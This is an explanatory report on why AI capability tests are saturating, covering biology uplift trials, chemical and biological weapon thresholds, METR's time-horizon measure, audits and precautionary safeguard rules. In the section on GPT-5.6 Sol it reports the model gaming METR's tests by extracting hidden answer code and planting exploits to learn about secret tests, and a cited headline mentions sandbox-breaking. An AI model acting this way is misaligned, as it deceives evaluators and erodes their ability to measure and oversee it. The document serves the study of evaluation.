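Opus 4.6 was also the first Anthropic model to pass the lower mark on all six computational biology tasks. On the creative biology questions, it scored more than four times as high as biology PhDs had on a subset of them. Scores on the long virology tasks are closer to the ceiling, and each is the best of five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, scored 89% on the first version, above both Opus models. The small declines on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 had become less capable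 at anything.

In the protocol trial, people with PhD-level expertise had to write a complete procedure for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Anthropic would stop using the trial to rule out the danger only if the protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

A test ceiling can't explain why Opus 4.6 appeared to help less than Opus 4.5, because a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures both leave a lot of room for improvement.

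The time limit is a more likely explanation. Participants using Opus 4.6 had three days, while those using Opus 4.5 had four. In an earlier trial, participants using Claude Opus 4 had two days and scored 0.50, with 8.4 critical failures. Across the three groups, both measures improve with the time allowed. People with an extra day may have corrected more of their mistakes. Each trial had a control group with the same deadline, so it would be fairer to compare how far each model's users outperformed their own controls.

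Chance is another possibility, since trials with human experts are usually small. Anthropic's other expert trial, on devising novel biological workflows, had twenty participants. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, and Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The graders judged no plan to be both highly creative and likely to succeed, or even broadly one of the two. The uplift has to be read alongside the absolute result, because a score can double and still be poor.

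The bottleneck may also lie partly outside the model. Suppose an expert needs 24 hours to write a protocol: 8 to look things up and 16 to decide what to trust and put it all together. A model that made the looking up instantaneous would save only a third of the time, and further improvements in its knowledge would save nothing more. The experts who probed Opus 4.6 for Anthropic reported that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. Users would then have to sort the ideas themselves, and a model with more ideas could give them more to sort.

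The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and a bottleneck in a three-day trial might not stop an attacker who has months. A short deadline can limit participants' performance just as a token limit can limit a model's. Still, the result shows that, at least under those conditions, a model that scores higher on automated biology tests doesn't necessarily help experts more. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss similarly did well on written questions about biological threats but fell short of experts at debugging protocols.

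Anthropic also lowered this trial's threshold for an important signal of increasing capability, from an average below 4.5 critical failures to one below 1.8, after consulting experts about what goes wrong when people carry out a protocol. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged comfortably more failures than either threshold. But the change makes it easier to rule out dangerous capability in later models, because a model whose users average three failures would have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one.

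### Claude Opus 5.5 and the threshold for novel weapons

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers making weapons that are not novel, and CB-2 covers making novel ones. Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Treating a model as having reached CB-1 is a decision about safeguards, and it doesn't require proof that an amateur using the model would succeed in making a weapon.

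To assess Opus 5.5 against the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below that threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, kept the earlier model below the threshold. Anthropic said these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human expertise.

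If the tests are near their ceilings, the model's persistent weaknesses are better evidence for this argument than the similar test scores, because evaluators saw the model fail at something it would need to do.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, says that most of the decision depended on people probing the model. They found that the model had poor strategic judgement, lacked expert-level ideas and gave technical guidance that was not well calibrated. The conclusion therefore depends on the testers' skill and effort. METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it examined the model's effect on AI research (METR, 2026), so the test gives no independent support for the biological decision.

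Whether a model reaches CB-2 depends as much on how the threshold is defined as on the evidence. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to describe the threshold as assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

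In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, as reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model below CB-2 may therefore still add significantly to the threat, because a capable team can supply the judgement that the model lacks.

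In a later exercise, in November, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed progress that appeared in one measure but barely in another. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the system card, reports that teams used the model to write scientific proposals, including some about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no proposal written with any model had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

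The low feasibility scores leave plenty of headroom, but a floor effect may also hide real improvements that are too small to move a proposal from 2 to 3. The commentary agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but reasonably asks what result would have put the model above that threshold.

Anthropic adds protections before a model crosses CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company introduced measures in response to both thresholds for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only CB-1. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the public versions of the Mythos models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards block most biology research tasks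 and that organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

Those safeguards matter most for people who already have training and a laboratory. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Such users may spot wrong answers that would mislead a novice, so the same model could be considerably more dangerous when they use it than the laboratory trial suggests.

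## How to bound a threat when the tests are saturated

A score at the test ceiling gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Evaluators should report it as a lower bound and say that they have no upper bound, because readers will take a single figure such as 99% for the model's full ability. A lower bound can't justify lighter safeguards, but developers can use it to set the minimum capability they plan for.

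The unit of the bound also matters. Few people could say what "at least 99% on Cybench" means for a power company. METR expresses its bounds in hours of human work, which are easier to relate to a threat.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, from very short ones to AI research projects lasting hours. It then had each model attempt every task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally it fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. One can write the curve as

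$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula in other symbols. The logarithm of $h$ is the model's ability, the logarithm of $t$ is the task's difficulty, and $k$ is the discrimination, which is the same for every task. The difference is that difficulty comes from timing people, not from the models' results.

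If $k$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time, 12-hour tasks 50% of the time and 108-hour tasks 10% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80%, but an attacker who can keep trying may accept a lower success rate. At the 10% rate that Gekker and colleagues used as their danger threshold, this model's horizon would be nine times its 50% horizon, if the curve still holds at lengths where METR has no tasks to check it.

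### Why the upper limit disappears

To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Suppose a suite has 100 four-hour tasks and five 16-hour tasks, and $k$ is 1. Models with different horizons would solve about this many:

| 50% time horizon | Four-hour tasks solved, of 100 | 16-hour tasks solved, of 5 |
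|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 | 1.0 |
| 16 hours | 80 | 2.5 |
| 64 hours | 94 | 4.0 |
| 256 hours | 98 | 4.7 |

The suite easily separates a model with a 4-hour horizon from one with a 16-hour horizon. Between horizons of 64 and 256 hours, the results differ by only about five tasks in total, a gap that a few broken tasks or lucky runs could hide. The lower end of the estimate therefore stays fairly firm while the upper end becomes unreliable. If a model solved all five of the 16-hour tasks at the first attempt, those results would put its horizon above about 19 hours with 95% confidence but would set no upper limit.

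Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is five and a half times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.4 times the bottom. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed it to eight or 20. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Because the interval is so wide, this was weak evidence that progress was speeding up, though many people took it as a sign of that.

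For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". Just five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, and METR considers measurements in that range unstable.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 a different problem made the upper limit even less certain. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

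| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The longest of these times, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the results robust.

How to treat runs with cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Counting cheating as failure is suitable for a lower bound, because the model gets no credit for work it didn't do. But using the resulting 11.3 hours in a rule-out would be a mistake, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Repairing the tasks and running them again is better. The cheating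 itself is also evidence, because extracting hidden code is a small act of hacking.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This argument from continuity was reasonable for Sol, but METR's own measurement added almost nothing to the upper limit.

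### The November 2026 update

METR has since added tasks to its suite that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

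These second-hand figures fit the older ones. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, and at that pace a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 46 hours. Longer tasks have therefore restored some of the measure's range.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The evaluation-design task has a floor effect, so METR could miss progress until a model produces a design its staff judge useful.

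This split between checkable work and judgement affects how far a time horizon generalises. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR scores its original tasks automatically, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that few of them punish mistakes. He also considers the group of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative. These objections limit what the benchmark shows, but he goes too far in concluding that it shows almost nothing of substance, because the same suite has ranked successive models sensibly for years. "At least 16 hours" is a lower bound for tidy software tasks, and a model may manage much less when the work is messy.

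### Other ways to get a bound

Evaluators with a saturated test have at least six other sources of evidence, which differ in what they can bound, what they cost and how long they take.

| Method | What it can bound | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Ability from above and below, while models still fail some tasks | At least $160,000 to time people on 50 tasks of 32 hours | Months |
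| Unsolved problems | Ability from below | No human timing, but experts must check the answers | Short for the run, longer for the checking |
| Linked tests | A model's place on a common scale, if at least one test has headroom | Low when scores already exist | Days |
| Uplift trials | How much a model helps particular users | High, with many participants and supervisors | Months |
| Expert judgement | Whatever the experts are in a position to know | Low | Days to weeks |
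| Outside audit | Effects inside a company, including those of unreleased models | Four researchers for 11 weeks in METR's audit of Anthropic | About three months |

Harder tasks are the most direct remedy, and they become more expensive as models improve. In early 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimated that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, and timing two people on every one, could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is 3,200 hours of specialist work. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost $160,000. To cost a million, it would have to average about $310 an hour. That is plausible if the work needs scarce specialists or if many attempts fail, but the true cost could be well below a million.

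The growth in testing costs is more worrying than the total. Timing a person on a task twice as long costs twice as much, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, the cost of timing one suitably hard task rises about tenfold a year. Lengthening the hardest tasks from 30 hours to 160 would cover another 2.4 doublings, keeping the test useful for less than nine more months. Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a person would take, as METR did for its longer tasks, but errors in those estimates directly cause errors in the measured horizon.

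Results from a new suite also can't be compared directly with old models' results. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available (METR, 2026). Esposito and Zhang expect too few good tests to be built, because the organisation that pays for a benchmark gets only part of the benefit. They recommend sustained public funding and pools of live questions that are kept secret, with public procedures for using them.

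Evaluators who use unsolved problems don't have to time humans or write an answer key that could contain errors. If a model proves an open theorem or finds an unknown flaw in a phone, nobody can attribute the result to an easy test. As with FrontierCyber's challenges, though, a model may fail only because no solution exists, and evaluators have to test rival models at the same time.

METR has tried a related approach that gives partial credit. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent speedup. It then looked for the budget at which a person and a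 model would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The model is the better buy only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These results set an upper limit on how useful those models were for this job, but the figure for human spending is very uncertain and newer models may do much better.

### Linking tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a formula much like the one for single items:

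$$s_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(C_m - D_j)}}$$

Here $s_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on test $j$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, and $D_j$ and $a_j$ are the test's difficulty and discrimination. If the same model has taken two tests, its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and $a_j$ is 1 for both. The hard test must then be about four points more difficult. If model B scores 50% on the hard test, it is two points more capable than A, although on the easy test it would score only 98% to A's 88%.

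Linking tests lets evaluators keep one scale as they replace saturated ones, and it takes little extra work because developers already publish many of the scores. But the common scale can't set an upper limit on the ability of a model that reaches the top of every linked test.

People have used the index to extend METR's chart beyond its longest tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. He then compares these estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. By his figures, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas the index implied horizons of roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

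Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed. Its horizons reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam says an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The comparison gives good reason to distrust extrapolated horizons as forecasts of everyday usefulness, but it doesn't put an upper limit on threat, because employees who hand routine work to a model aren't trying to get its best performance.

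### Asking people, and sending in auditors

An uplift trial can measure what a neatly defined task leaves out, because real people have to complete work with the model's help. If the trial is large enough, the interval around its estimate gives a useful upper limit on the uplift as well as a lower one. But that upper limit applies only to the users, models and time allowed in the trial, and newer models come out during a trial and after it, as happened after the laboratory trial with novices.

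Expert judgement is much faster. A company can survey its staff within days, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, but the answers are limited by what staff can observe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated such answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them.

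Those polls were part of the most ambitious outside audit so far. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had access to data on training and computation, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

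The saturated tests could not give an estimate with both an upper and a lower bound. Including unreleased models also affected the estimate. An earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card had put the speedup at 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. But METR warned that the index covers work that is easy to check and may overstate the real gain.

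The cause of the speedup is less certain than its size. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The company said the material was confidential and could help competitors speed up their research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that auditors get access only at the companies' discretion. An audit of this kind can produce a better bound than any benchmark, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

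### A forecast for mid-2027

The METR researcher who estimated the cost of the new tasks also forecast that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

By December 2026 much of the evidence suggested that the tests were saturating. AISI's Zero Energy range lasted for one use. *Think Fast*, a suite that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, is nearly exhausted. Its creators had predicted that horizons without written reasoning would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and says a confident estimate is difficult because the model solves nearly everything. If the horizon on METR's tasks was one working week in September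 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be nearly seven working weeks by July 2027.

Some tests from 2026 are still far from saturated. No model has solved an Elite challenge in FrontierCyber, and none has designed an evaluation that METR's staff would use. But to rule out a threat, a test must also be easier than causing the harm. An attacker could cripple a hospital without being able to solve an Elite challenge, so a score of zero on those challenges rules out very little. The evaluation-design task is more useful, since a model that can't do it probably can't replace a whole research team, though it could still speed the team up considerably.

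The forecast has largely come true in cybersecurity, earlier than predicted. It may be too broad for biology and AI research, because models still clearly fail some tests of judgement and of work with human experts.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

If no method gives a convincing upper limit, the developer still has to choose its safeguards. One rule is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed it. The reasoning is a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is above the threshold, $L$ the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and $c$ the cost of the safeguards, which the developer and its users pay either way. The safeguards are worth having when

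$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the break-even chance of danger is 5%. In the earlier worked example, the chance of danger after a lower score on the unsaturated test was 1.4%, which is low enough to justify lighter safeguards. After full marks on the saturated test it was 21%, which is too high to justify them.

OpenAI has applied the rule twice in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, describes the first launch that the company treated as High, which it did as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began a limited release. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening controls, staff would have spent the 25 days before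 the designation working with a Critical model under weaker ones.

One objection is that the rule restricts harmless models. If each model has a 21% chance of being dangerous, nearly four in five of the models under stricter safeguards would not need them. Security staff would lose help with testing their own networks, and biologists would lose help with ordinary research. The rule could also become permanent, since every new model reaches the top of a saturated test.

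Developers can reduce this burden without giving up the rule. For example, OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests and reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. The rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because they have to treat an unclear result as dangerous. If they could treat it as safe, they would benefit from keeping the saturated test.

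This reply is weaker for small developers, who may be unable to afford better tests, and for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's access controls. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so the rule should define "cannot rule out" as a probability above a stated figure. The rule works best when the safeguards are proportionate and easy to lift, and is harder to defend when the only safeguard is to stop development.

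### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has changed what it does when a threshold becomes unclear. It had previously pledged to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards a threshold required. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, is built around roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports on the overall danger from its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

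There is a sound argument for the change. A pass/fail threshold works when the test produces a clear result, and the tests for Opus 4.6 did not. In a risk report, a company can combine weak evidence from many sources and state how confident it is. Outsiders can then criticize particular steps, as METR did with the staff survey. A pause by one company may also achieve little if its rivals continue.

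Critics can answer that the old policy specified in advance what would happen. A company that writes an overall assessment after seeing the results can keep finding that the risk is acceptable, and readers will struggle to say which result should have changed its mind. Anthropic could also have adopted the reports to describe risk better while keeping its pledge to pause.

The new policy still has thresholds, and one of them shows the difficulty. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point, but METR later estimated the overall speedup at about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts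 for 80% of the extra pace, the speedup from AI alone would be about 1.8, slightly below the threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

Nobody can settle that from an interval this wide. The precautionary rule doesn't require an answer, because the company can't rule out a threshold in the middle of the range. Anthropic would do well to put the planned protections in place now and debate the exact figure later.

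### A reporting statement

Developers could make both test results and risk reports easier to check by always stating five things. An invented example for a cybersecurity test might look like this, using the curve from the start of the section with $k$ equal to 1:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Score | In October 2026 the model solved 38 of 40 tasks, with one attempt at each. It solved all five of the longest tasks, which take an expert 16 hours. |
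| Real ceiling | 38. Two tasks have graders that reject correct solutions. |
| Adaptation tried | We removed the model's refusals, spent $200,000 on fine-tuning and gave it a terminal and a browser. Doubling the spending left the score at 38, which shows nothing because the score could not rise. |
| Bound obtained | The model's 50% time horizon on tasks of this kind is at least 19 hours, with 95% confidence. We have no upper bound. |
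| What remains unbounded | Attacks that take an expert longer than 16 hours, networks with active defenders, and the effect of better scaffolds, larger budgets or a skilled human partner. We are therefore treating the model as above the threshold. |
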